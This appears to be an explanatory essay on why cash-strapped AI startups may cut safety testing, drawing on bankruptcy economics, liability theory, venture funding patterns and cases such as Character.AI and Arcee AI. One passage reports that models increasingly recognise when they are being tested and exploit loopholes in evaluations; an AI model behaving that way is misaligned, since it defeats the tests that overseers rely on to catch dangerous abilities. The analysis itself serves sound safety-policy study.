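# Cash-strapped AI startups and the incentive to cut safety corners

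## What a cash-strapped AI developer is and why its caution matters

A cash-strapped AI developer is a company that trains its own AI models and cannot keep operating for long without new investment, a sale or sharply higher revenue. The worry about such companies is mostly economic, because checking a model for dangerous abilities takes money and time, and they have little of either. They may therefore hire few safety staff, shorten their tests, or market their models as refusing fewer requests than competitors' models. If something then goes badly wrong, much of the damage could fall on people who never bought anything from the developer. But a company under this pressure will not necessarily cut corners, and may, for instance, stop training models altogether.

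The companies discussed here build general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A small developer trains such models with far less money than the leading laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time. It moves every few months, so a model at the frontier in spring can be well behind it by autumn.

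A developer produces a model through a training run, a long computation on many specialised chips. It can then keep the model on its own servers and charge for access, or it can release an open-weight model by letting anyone download the model's numerical parameters, known as weights. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model, because copies stay on other people's machines even if the developer later finds a dangerous flaw or goes out of business.

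Safety work means testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, securing it against theft and responding to incidents. Testing has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Testing a capable model competently therefore takes serious research, which a company with a dozen engineers and a deadline will struggle to do.

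### Burn rate and runway

A company's burn rate is the cash it loses each month. Its runway is the number of months it can keep operating, which is its cash divided by its burn rate. A developer with $12 million in cash that burns $1.5 million a month has a runway of eight months. If it spends $3 million of that cash on a training run, the runway drops to six months. If it instead lays off staff to cut its burn rate to $1 million a month, the runway grows to twelve months.

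A company's runway is a forecast that holds only while its burn rate stays the same. In August 2024, for example, Google hired the founders and some of the researchers of Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, and licensed its technology. Dominic Perella, then the interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that the deal gave the company enough money for the next 18 months, as Capital Brief relayed. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, 26 months after the deal. By then it had cut costs and found new sources of revenue, as companies with a short runway generally try to do. It had also largely stopped trying to build large language models, where Perella said it was competing with richer companies like Google and OpenAI.

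### Why model developers run short sooner than software firms

An ordinary software company can sell a modest first version and use the revenue to help fund the second. Serving one more customer costs it very little. A model developer has to pay for a training run before it has anything to sell. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of a frontier-sized run in late 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, soon to approach $1 billion. Some developers, such as the American startup Arcee AI, spend far less, but they also need the money upfront.

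The second difficulty is that the product loses its value quickly. The best public estimate of how quickly comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) compares the costs of OpenAI's GPT-5 with all of the company's revenue from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue in those four months was about $6 billion, and the computing power needed to serve users cost about $4 billion. That left a gross profit of roughly $2 billion, a margin of about 30%, compared with 60–80% at a typical software company. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that profit. OpenAI had also spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, and GPT-5's successor arrived before GPT-5 had earned that back.

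Competitors were a large part of the reason. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. Sevilla and colleagues suggest thinking of frontier models as "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure" whose value the owner must extract before a rival makes it obsolete.

These numbers are educated guesses from press reports, and research can't be cleanly divided between models. Some of the $5 billion surely helped later models. Sevilla and colleagues do not find the loss alarming, since a company can lose money for years as long as it convinces investors that profits will come. That was a reasonable defence for OpenAI in 2025. A cash-strapped developer is in trouble because it may fail to convince them. It also has far fewer customers than OpenAI to help cover the cost of a training run, though its runs are usually cheaper.

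Character.AI's accounts show that running models can ruin a company financially, even without the cost of building them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, relays figures from a court declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. To save money, it stopped developing its own foundation models (the large general-purpose models that products are built on) and adapted open-weight models from other developers. Even so, computing cost it $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, nearly three times what it paid in salaries and benefits, and in August it was still losing $8–9 million a month. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)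 reports that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, which would cover a little over two months of losses at the August rate.

Lawsuits from families over the suicide or self-harm of teenage users also contributed. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs. Adams also stated in the declaration that many employees left because they had begun to doubt that the company would survive. A company that is running out of money can lose people it never decided to dismiss, and some of them may be the ones who know how its safeguards work.

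### What became of the startups of early 2024

*Generative AI funding* (2026), a February review by the financial data company S&P Global, gives a broader view than Character.AI or a single high-profile bankruptcy. It revisited 14 startups that had been front-runners in generative AI two years earlier, most of them model developers and all with easy access to capital at the time. Nine of the 14 had stalled. Three of the ten best funded had gone bankrupt, been hollowed out, or been through an acqui-hire, a deal in which a larger company hires a startup's staff, often licensing its technology too, without buying the whole firm. Only Stability AI, known for its image generators, seemed to be recovering financially.

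Acqui-hires had by then become a familiar way out. Fortune (2024) called them a new blueprint for large technology companies after three in five months: Microsoft hired much of Inflection's staff in March 2024, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June, and Google did so with Character.AI in August. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* counted at least six such arrangements between early 2024 and 2025, and noted that the startup left behind often struggled to survive. The founders and many researchers move to secure jobs, while the startup keeps its product and users but has fewer people to look after them.

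In the S&P Global count, "stalled" refers to valuation, the price that investors put on the whole company. S&P Global calls this a crude measure and adds that the stalled companies are not necessarily failing. A startup that raised a great deal in 2023 and spent it slowly might have a flat valuation and enough money to last for years. The sample is also small and includes only companies that investors once valued (or were assumed to value) at over $1 billion, so we can infer little from it about the many developers that never got that far. The review does show that early success and plentiful funding gave weak protection. Most of the other former front-runners had raised nothing since, or had changed strategy once they saw that they could not keep pace with the leading model providers. The change of strategy matters because a company that stops training its own models can no longer release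 a dangerous new one.

AI companies took in more than $200 billion in 2025, half of all technology funding, but S&P Global found that the money was concentrated at two ends of the market. Very large rounds went to a select group of companies, chiefly those building foundation models, while early-stage money went to startups that specialise in a single field such as law, healthcare or coding. Between them, S&P Global describes a "middle class" of companies that raised money in the excitement of 2024 and now face a sorting process, with more mergers and acqui-hires to come. A small developer of general-purpose models that is no longer new belongs to this middle group. It is too expensive to fund as a specialist, and investors who want to back a large developer can buy shares in one.

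Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, have instead raised money by listing in Hong Kong, and by June 2026 both were looking to raise more on the mainland. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Zhipu had an adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion yuan in 2025, more than four times its revenue of 724 million. It hoped to raise another 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion), mainly to develop models. That amount would cover losses at the 2025 rate for well over four years. A developer can therefore lose a great deal of money without being cash-strapped, as long as someone is willing to cover the loss.

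### Small, short of cash and behind

Small, cash-strapped and behind the frontier are separate descriptions of an AI developer, and any one can apply without the others. The three groups overlap a good deal, and people often speak of them as though they were the same companies.

Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, is small compared with the leading laboratories, but it was not short of cash. It had raised more than $1 billion by late 2025, according to Axios. Google, Meta and Microsoft can fund AI from the large cash flows of their other businesses. If one company's models fell a year behind the frontier, it would be embarrassing, but the company would still be able to pay its staff.

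Even a frontier company like OpenAI can have trouble raising money. In December 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, after lowering its target from $30 billion. Its operating loss in the previous quarter was $13.5 billion, or $4.5 billion a month, so the round would cover between four and five months of such losses. An operating loss usually includes non-cash expenses such as shares given to staff, so it differs from cash spent, and these figures don't show when OpenAI would run out of money. But if a shortage of money makes developers careless, it could affect large developers as well as small ones.

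Character.AI met all three conditions in its last year. By then, however, it no longer strictly counted as a small developer as defined here, because it had stopped training its own foundation models.

A small company that releases a model without publishing any test for dangerous abilities is not necessarily short of money. It may have been unable to afford a test, but it may also have had the money and lacked anyone who knew how to run one, or it may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that a model so far behind the frontier could not do much harm. Only the first reason involves a shortage of money, and more funding would do little to change the last.

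### Why one careless developer matters to everyone

One careless company can substantially raise the risk for everybody, even if it is minor and the others behave well. Suppose that ten developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in the year is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If one of the ten becomes careless and its own chance rises to 10%, the overall chance nearly doubles, to 1 − (0.90 × 0.99⁹), or about 17.8%.

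The other nine companies can do little about this. If all nine halve their own risk to 0.5%, the total falls from 17.8% to about 14.0%. If only the careless company halves its risk, to 5%, the total falls to about 13.2%. Even if the nine posed no risk at all, the remaining 10% would exceed the total for ten careful developers. On these numbers, an hour of safety work reduces the total risk most at the careless company, which is also the least likely to do that work.

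The percentages are invented for illustration. The calculation also rests on two assumptions. One is that the chances are independent, so a disaster at one developer doesn't change the chance of a disaster at another. This is doubtful, because developers copy each other's methods and build on the same open-weight models, and so may share flaws. If their disasters tend to coincide, the chance of at least one is lower than the figures above, but the careless company accounts for a larger share of it. In the extreme case, where the careful developers fail only in years when the careless one does, the yearly risk is 10%, all of it due to the careless company, compared with 1% if all ten are careful and fail together.

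The other assumption is that all ten developers can cause a disaster, and for cash-strapped developers this is the more important of the two. A company whose models are too weak to help anyone attack a power grid or make a pathogen adds almost nothing to the total risk, however careless it is. If its chance of causing a disaster is zero and the other nine developers each have a 1% chance, the total is about 8.6%, slightly less than for the ten careful developers at the start.

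## How a short runway changes the decision to test or release

A developer that has just finished training a model can release it at once or spend several more weeks testing it for dangerous abilities. The tests cost money, and the delay often costs more, because the developer keeps paying salaries and computing bills while the model earns nothing. Testing lowers the chance of a disaster, but the developer gains from that only to the extent that it would have paid for the disaster itself. Economists studying corporate debt and accident law worked out most of the consequences decades before the first large language model.

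### Risk-shifting

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, observed that nobody will lend $100 million to a company whose owner has put in only $10,000. Such an owner would favour ventures with a small chance of a huge payoff, because the owner would keep most of the gains and the lenders would bear most of the losses. Economists call this behaviour risk-shifting, and Jensen and Meckling compared it to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a very small stake of your own.

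Suppose an owner owes lenders $100 million and can choose between two projects. The safe project returns $110 million for certain, which leaves the owner $10 million. The risky project returns either $200 million or nothing, with equal odds. Its average return is only $100 million, so it is the worse project. But the owner keeps $100 million if it succeeds and owes nothing more if it fails, which is worth $50 million on average. If the owner chooses the risky project, the owner gains $40 million on average and the lenders lose $50 million, so together they are $10 million worse off.

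Lenders can usually anticipate this. In Jensen and Meckling's analysis, lenders assume that the owner will gamble, so they pay less for the company's debt and the owner bears the waste. The owner then has a reason to accept restrictions in the loan contract or pay for an outside audit. These defences seem to work fairly well. Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee (2012), in *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?*, found risk-shifting only among distressed companies that had hidden their distress.

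A small AI developer raises most of its money by selling shares, so it may have few lenders to exploit. The people in the lenders' position are outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker shuts down with the model's help. They lose if the developer's gamble fails and get nothing if it succeeds. Unlike lenders, they never agreed to a price for taking the risk and have no contract that could restrict the developer, so the protections Jensen and Meckling describe don't cover them.

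### The last gamble

Shareholders in a bankrupt company lose their shares but don't have to pay its remaining debts. In *The Effects of Imminent Bankruptcy on Stockholder Risk Preferences and Behavior*, Golbe (1981) pointed out that this can make them want the company to take risks, even if they dislike risk in their own finances.

The effect is strongest close to failure. Suppose a company can take a bet that wins or loses $20 million with equal odds. If the company is worth $100 million, its shareholders end up with $120 million or $80 million, and on average they gain nothing. If it is worth $5 million, they end up with $25 million or zero, which averages $12.5 million, two and a half times what they had. If the bet loses, someone else absorbs the other $15 million. Gollier, Koehl and Rochet, in *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, show that once a company's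 value falls below a certain level, it puts as much as it can into the risky project.

Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, listed names that economists have given to such bets, including "gambling on resurrection" and "fourth-quarter football". (A football team that is losing near the end of a game throws long, risky passes, since losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little.) But they doubted that gambling explained the collapse of many American savings and loan associations in the 1980s. An owner who hoped for a profit would still have checked borrowers and kept proper loan records, and many of these owners did neither. Akerlof and Romer concluded that these owners were looting, meaning that they took out more than the business was worth and left the government, which insured the deposits, to cover the losses.

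A founder who is gambling on survival still needs the product to work. We should therefore expect the company to keep the tests whose absence customers would notice, such as those of how well the model writes code, and to drop the ones that mainly protect people who aren't customers. If it dropped both kinds, gambling on survival would be a poor explanation for its choices.

### The judgment-proof problem

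A company is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident. For that person, the accident is no worse than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

This weakens the incentive to take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $1,500 and lowers the chance of the accident by two percentage points. It prevents $2,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But it saves the person with $30,000 only $600 on average, and a person who cares only about money will not buy it. More generally, Shavell proved that under strict liability, where whoever causes an accident has to pay for it, people with very few assets take no care. Above a certain level of assets, people take more care the more they own. The problem is milder under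 a negligence rule, where someone who took proper care owes nothing.

Shavell also noted that people with few assets are too willing to take up dangerous activities in the first place. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would never have to pay for most of them. Similarly, an AI developer might skimp on testing a model that it should not have released at all.

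Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, found that when precautions cost money, as AI testing does, someone who might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little. Victims can't claim money already spent on precautions, so the injurer effectively gets a discount on them. The discount is roughly equal to the chance of the accident. If a developer thinks its model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, testing feels about 2% cheaper, which will rarely change the decision.

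### When skipping the test pays

We can combine the three ideas in one condition. A company that cares only about its own money will skip the test if

c + ΔS·V > Δp·min(H, W)

The left side is what testing costs the company, made up of the direct cost of the test, c, and the damage done by the delay. ΔS is the chance of survival the company loses by waiting, and V is the company's value if it survives. The right side is what the company gains by testing. Δp is how much testing lowers the probability of an accident, H is the harm the accident would do, W is the most the company can lose, and min(H, W) is the smaller of H and W.

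The judgment-proof problem appears in W, the most the company can pay, because the company ignores any harm beyond that amount. The last gamble appears in ΔS·V, which is large when a delay could put the company out of business. The decision is also a case of risk-shifting, because the company keeps V if the early release works, while outsiders bear H − W if it goes wrong.

Suppose a small company will be worth $200 million if it survives and can lose at most that amount. A safety test costs $1 million, and the delay lowers the company's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. An accident would do $10 billion of harm, and testing lowers its probability by 1.5 percentage points. Testing therefore costs the company $1 million + 0.15 × $200 million = $31 million on average and saves it 0.015 × $200 million = $3 million. The company skips the test, even though testing would have prevented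 an average of 0.015 × $10 billion = $150 million of harm.

A large company with 50,000 to lose would have to pay for the whole accident. Testing and delay together would cost it 21, because a few weeks without the new model would reduce its revenue but not threaten its survival. Since 21 is less than 150, the company tests.

These figures are invented, and the large company differs from the small one in two ways. It has more to lose, and it can afford to wait. Changing one of these at a time for the small company shows how much each matters:

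| | Can lose only 200 | Would pay the full 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs 15 points of survival chance | 31 against 3: skips | 31 against 150: tests |
| Delay does not affect survival | 1 against 3: tests | 1 against 150: tests |

The company skips the test only when it is short of time and unable to pay for the harm an accident would cause. A small company with plenty of cash tests, even though it would leave most of the victims uncompensated, because the test is a small burden compared with the risk of losing the company. A company in a hurry also tests if it would bear the full cost of an accident. This could happen if a rich parent company were liable for its debts, or if insurance were compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses the insurance remedy.

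Size alone does little to stop a company from skipping tests, because a big company in financial danger has more to lose from a delay as well as from an accident. Suppose the large company is also worth 50,000 and a delay would lower its chance of survival by one percentage point. The delay then costs it 500, far more than the 150 it would save by testing, so it skips the test.

Skipping a test is sometimes reasonable. If the small company's model is so weak that it could do at most 50 of harm, the test would prevent only 0.75 of harm on average and cost 1 even before counting any delay, so it isn't worth running, even for the public.

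The figure of 1.5 percentage points assumes that the test works and that the company acts on a bad result. Δp is lower for every developer when models recognise that they are being tested, a problem that Bengio and colleagues describe. Δp is zero at a company that would release the model whatever the result. A company with two months of cash may be in that position, since fixing a dangerous model takes longer than testing it.

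### How runway enters the calculation

In the example, 30 of the 31 comes from the threat to the company's survival, and that threat depends mostly on its runway. Suppose investors will not commit until the model is out, and the company then has a 10% chance each month of closing a funding round. With four months of cash, an immediate release gives it a 34% chance of survival. Spending two of those months on testing lowers that chance by 15 points, to 19%. The same delay lowers it by about 7 points with a year of cash, and by about half a point with three years. On these assumptions, testing becomes worthwhile for the small company when its runway reaches about 30 months.

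A short runway also gives the company less to lose. The 3 on the right side of the condition is the expected loss when an accident would destroy a company worth 200. But a company with a 34% chance of survival will probably be worth nothing anyway, so its expected loss is closer to 1.

The harm a delay does to a developer is less certain than these figures suggest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that safety work is especially expensive when being first is an advantage, but they acknowledge that it may not be one in AI. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and has a better idea of what customers want. If two months make little difference to customers or investors, ΔS is small and a developer with little cash might still test, although it would have to pay its staff for those two months.

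### What reverses the result

Customers can reverse this incentive by refusing to buy an untested model. Testing then raises the company's chance of survival, and ΔS becomes negative. If a test report raises that chance by 5 points, the left side of the condition is 1 − 0.05 × 200 = −9, and the company tests even if it thinks an accident is impossible. However, Askell and colleagues expect most buyers to know little about how safe an AI system is, just as they cannot inspect aviation software. A developer might therefore buy the cheapest test that satisfies its customers. Customers also worry mainly about harm to themselves, and may not ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

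Founders who care about strangers can also reverse the decision. On average, the test prevents 147 of harm that the small company would never have paid for. If its founders would give up about 19 cents of the company's money to spare other people a dollar of harm, that adds 28 to the right side, and testing breaks even. Many founders of AI companies probably care that much. Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, treat companies as purely profit-driven only as a kind of worst case. They call the assumption implausible and warn that it can be self-fulfilling.

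But concern for the world can also lead founders to release the model untested, even if they sincerely count every dollar of harm to strangers. Suppose they believe that their company's survival is worth 2,000 to humanity, perhaps because they expect to build safer AI than their competitors. The delay then seems to cost 300, twice the harm that the test would prevent.

A large enough harm makes big companies judgment-proof as well. Shavell noted that bad drugs, oil spills or radioactive releases could exhaust the assets of even large enterprises. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, or 10,000,000 in the units used here. The large company can still lose only 50,000. If testing lowers the probability of the disaster by 1.5 points, the company saves 750, well above 21, so it still tests. But such a disaster is presumably much less likely than an ordinary accident. If testing lowers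 its probability by one in 10,000, the company saves only 5 and skips the test, which would have prevented 1,000 of harm on average. Askell and colleagues likewise argue that a company may give too little weight to catastrophes if its losses cannot exceed what it is able to pay.

The condition also assumes that a court always holds the responsible company liable. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes injurers who cannot pay from injurers who are never caught. Rich companies can also escape being caught, and this could be common in AI because investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. If the large company in the original example has only a 10% chance of having to pay, testing saves it 15 instead of 150. That is less than 21, so it stops testing.

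### A young company's reputation

A young AI company owns little besides its reputation, since it often rents its computers and its researchers can leave. A single scandal could put it out of business, so one might expect it to be more careful than an established company.

The example already counts damage to the company's reputation, because setting W at 200 assumes that an accident would destroy the whole company, which is the most a company can lose. The founders can lose more, because their own reputations will follow them to their next jobs. But testing lowers the chance of an accident by only 1.5 percentage points, so the founders would have to value their reputations at almost $1.9 billion for this alone to make the test worthwhile.

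In most economic models before 1989, especially Bengt Holmström's, reputation has the strongest effect at the start of a career, when each action reveals the most about a person. Diamond's *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (1989) showed that the opposite can happen. In Diamond's model, some borrowers have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and some can choose. Lenders see only whether a borrower defaults, not which project the borrower picked. At first they charge everyone the same high interest rate to cover losses on the risky borrowers. As those borrowers default and drop out, the rate falls for the rest, and a clean record becomes worth protecting. Borrowers who can choose therefore tend to gamble when young and switch to safe projects if they survive.

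This happens only if there are enough bad borrowers at the start. If there are few, reputation can restrain young borrowers from the beginning. Diamond's result also depends on many risky projects turning out well, so lenders need a long clean record to tell safe borrowers from risky ones. Similarly, if serious AI accidents are rare, an untested model will usually cause no more trouble than a tested one, so outsiders will learn little about which developers are careful.

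A company also has to last long enough to benefit from a good reputation. Askell and colleagues expect reputation to encourage safety at companies that look far enough ahead to care about repeated dealings with customers and regulators, and a company with four months of cash can hardly do that. Maksimovic and Titman (1991) showed in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* that debt can similarly make a company's promise of high quality less believable, although it can have the opposite effect at companies whose assets would sell for a lot in a liquidation. A model that competitors have overtaken would probably not sell for much.

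A reputation for caution helps a struggling company most when investors treat caution as a sign of strength. A developer that delays a release to finish its tests shows that it has enough money to wait, which a more desperate competitor could not easily imitate. The delay might then make it easier to raise money, but only if investors know about the tests and don't take the delay as a sign that the model isn't ready.

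## What investors reward and what they refuse to fund

Whether a delay for testing helps or hurts a company's fundraising depends on what its investors want. Most young developers turn first to venture capital funds. A fund's managers raise money from pension funds, universities and other institutions, known as limited partners, and buy shares in perhaps a few dozen young companies. They usually have about ten years to sell those shares at a profit, either after a company lists on the stock market or when a larger company buys it. The managers typically keep a fifth of the profit and bear very little of the losses, so they have a personal reason to favor risk.

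### Money in stages

A venture fund usually gives a company money in stages. Each round pays for a year or two of work, after which the company has to raise another, ideally at a higher share price. A small seed round comes first, then Series A, Series B and so on. Funding in stages limits what the fund loses on failures. Suppose a developer needs $50 million in total, and the fund pays $10 million first and the other $40 million only if the first model does well. If one company in ten gets that far, the fund spends an average of $14 million per company.

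Each funding stage gives the company a deadline. Suppose a developer raises enough money to operate for 20 months. If the next round takes six months to arrange, the company has 14 months to produce something that will impress new investors. Two months of testing would use up a seventh of that time. If the company misses its targets, it may have to sell shares at a lower price than in the last round, which leaves the founders with a smaller part of the company.

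The investor who leads a round often gets a seat on the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. Asking at every meeting when the model will be out may be enough to reduce safety testing, even if the director never asks for fewer tests. Board meetings are private, so how often this happens is mostly guesswork. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues more generally that AI startups with large losses can lose their investors if revenue doesn't grow as promised, so their managers worry about survival as well as winning the market. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

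### Why funds prefer long shots

Suppose an investor can choose between two companies. The first has a 50% chance of tripling the investor's money and otherwise fails, so it returns 1.5 times the money on average. The second has only a 5% chance of returning fifty times the money and otherwise fails, so it returns 2.5 times the money on average.

Someone who could make only one investment might sensibly choose the first kind of company, but a fund that makes many will prefer the second. If it backs 30 of the second kind, there is a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that all of them fail and the fund loses everything. But a single success returns 1.67 times the whole fund, which is already better than the average for 30 companies of the first kind. With 100 companies, the chance that all fail drops to 0.6%.

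A few companies produce most of the profit in venture investing, a pattern investors call the power law. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, described that year's giant deals as the greatest example of the pattern yet.

The second company's staff can't spread their risk this way, because each has only one job. The public is also exposed to more failures, since on average 15 of 30 companies of the first kind will fail, compared with 28 or 29 of the second kind. Many of those 28 or 29 will spend their last months short of cash while people are still using their models.

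A preference for long shots does not by itself make a fund oppose testing, though. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that testing lowers the chance of an accident that would destroy the company by 1.5 percentage points. The test then saves about 1.5% of the value of the fund's shares. Ignoring the test's direct cost, the fund gains if the delay reduces the company's chance of success by less than 1.5% of what it was. For the long shot, that means a fall from 5% to no lower than 4.925%, and for the safer company, from 50% to no lower than 49.25%. Since the proportional limit is the same, the fund will oppose testing more strongly at the long shot only if delay reduces that company's chance of success by a larger proportion. That is likely when one company takes most of the market and less likely when customers are willing to wait.

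Owning many companies can give a fund a reason to want more caution. Suppose a fund holds equal stakes in 20 AI companies, and an accident at one would destroy that company and lead to strict new rules that cut the value of the others by a tenth. The accident would cost the fund as much as losing 2.9 companies, so the fund has nearly three times as much reason to pay for a safety test as an investor who owns the same stake in that one company and nothing else. This example doesn't show whether any fund acts on that incentive.

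### What gets a company to the next round

Investors can't predict which company will return fifty times their money, so they look for signs. For a model developer, these are likely to include revenue, user growth, the pace of releases, and its models' rank on benchmarks (standard tests that compare models). The benefits of safety work barely show up in any of these, because serious accidents are rare even without it.

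Even revenue may not reflect the full value of a developer's safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushed those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier, however, could invest too little, because its customers did not pay it for the full benefit of its safety investment. Small developers that sell access to their models are in the supplier's position.

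*Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 people at 20 early-stage American AI startups. Many of them cared about scientific rigour but had trouble getting investors to value it. When two of them presented the science behind their products, investors dismissed it as a science project or a high school project. Another said that reported accuracy had to be at least 90%, whatever it measured. If the right answer was among a model's top three guesses less than 90% of the time, the company could count the top five instead.

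One founder's company trained its model on varied data so that it would work for more people. This lowered the model's measured accuracy, and competitors that used narrower data looked better in direct comparisons. Safety testing could put a developer at a similar disadvantage, since a company that looks hard for dangerous flaws will find more of them than one that doesn't look.

Another participant recalled that a previous startup had needed to grow slowly, but its venture investors wanted to "hype things up, get a lot of press, make a splash" so that they could raise the next round at a higher price and look good to their limited partners. Founders often resisted such pressure. Some turned down investors whose aims differed from their own, and several chose crowdfunding to keep control. One, who had already refused requests from clients, was looking for investors who would accept losing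 sales on principle. Plentiful money for AI made it easier to refuse investors, since a founder with several offers could reject one and still raise money.

These companies worked mostly in fields like healthcare and business analytics, had raised less than $50 million each, and often adapted models that others had trained. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT was released. The interviews show that some investors rewarded impressive numbers over sound ones. Investors probably treat the benchmark scores of general-purpose models the same way, though this is an inference.

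Plentiful funding can also cause harm. A consultant quoted in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) complained that investment keeps speculative products going long enough to reach the public and do damage, even though nobody needed them.

### Do startups with venture money behave worse?

The closest thing to a statistical test is *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), a survey of AI startups from early 2021. It received 225 responses, from about 6% of the companies contacted. About 58% of respondents had a set of ethical principles for AI. More than half of those with principles said that following them had led the company to turn down business, stop using some training data or dismiss an employee.

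Companies with money from institutional investors at Series A or later were about 25 percentage points less likely to have such principles, but Bessen and colleagues say in their abstract that these companies were more likely to have them. That claim seems to rest on a regression in which companies with both earlier funding and an institutional investor were more likely to have principles than the two separate effects would predict. But when the coefficients are added up, those companies were still about 16 points less likely to have principles than companies with neither. Only 11% of the sample, or roughly 18 companies, had such investors, so neither reading deserves much confidence. Funding had little clear connection with the costly steps.

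A link with a large technology company mattered more. Startups that shared data with one were 23 points more likely to have principles and 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. Bessen and colleagues suggest that the large companies may pass on their own norms, or may prefer partners that already share them. The survey results fit either explanation. The survey also covered issues such as bias and privacy, and a company that handles personal data carefully may never have tested whether its model could help with a cyberattack.

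### The developers that venture funds turned away

Venture money was abundant in 2026, but much of it went to very few companies. According to NVCA (2026), the American venture capital association, US startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months, and AI companies received 82.7% of it. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026), citing PitchBook's figures, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took over 60% of the money in the first half of the year.

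The third quarter was less extreme. Worldwide, a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, and half of the money went to companies founded since 2022, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). In October, US startups raised $20.83 billion, and AlleyWatch's *The October 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) found that 43 rounds of at least $100 million accounted for 68% of it. A new developer could therefore still raise a large sum. Companies that were out of favour fared badly, however, and shares in those that had last raised money in 2021 were selling at a 59.1% discount, according to Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*.

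On 2 August 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that American developers of open-weight models were struggling to interest venture funds, even though many people in Silicon Valley and Washington wanted an alternative to cheap Chinese models. "Every tier-one VC pretty much said no," Mark McQuade, the chief executive of Arcee AI, told the newspaper, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes*. Late in 2025, Arcee had bet much of its remaining cash on building the strongest open-weight model it could. OODA Loop's *The Race to Build an American Alternative to Cheap AI From China*, which reproduces the opening of the Journal's report, says the main training run took 33 days. ifeng's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a longer retelling in Chinese, groups Arcee with Reflection AI and Poolside, which were also betting on demand for an American alternative.

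PYMNTS quotes no fund explaining its refusal, but there are obvious commercial reasons. Dotan (2026) wrote in June that it was far from clear who would make money from cheap open models. Funds had also put hundreds of billions of dollars into a few leading laboratories, and Axios pointed out that open models threatened the profits expected from those investments. A fund that owns part of OpenAI therefore has little reason to invest in a competitor that gives its model away.

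Nothing in PYMNTS's account suggests that safety was another reason for the funds' refusal, although OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing at the time that open-weight models could be dangerous. The episode is good evidence that investors can refuse money to a capable small developer, but it shows almost nothing about whether they punish carelessness.

The refusals also didn't last. On 16 September, Dina's *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (2026) reported that investors now valued Arcee at more than $1 billion. Its 400-billion-parameter model had cost about $20 million. A brief DoNews notice, *Arcee获超1.5亿美元B轮融资* (2026), put the round at more than $150 million, enough for seven such models, and listed Microsoft and Hitachi among the investors.

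Arcee's bet paid off, and other founders will have noticed. The gamble looks better to them than it is, because developers that spent their last money on a model nobody wanted seldom make the news.

### Investors with other aims

A few investors do ask about ethics before they invest. Radical Ventures, a Canadian venture firm, includes a clause in its term sheets (which set out the main conditions of an investment) asking companies to adopt a policy for the ethical use of AI, according to RFK Human Rights. The firm has also published a framework for responsible AI at startups. A policy costs little to write, and *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin of research from New York University and Boston University, reports that startups gained nothing measurable from a policy alone. Investors did seem to reward startups that combined a policy with costly measures such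 as expert advice, staff training or better data.

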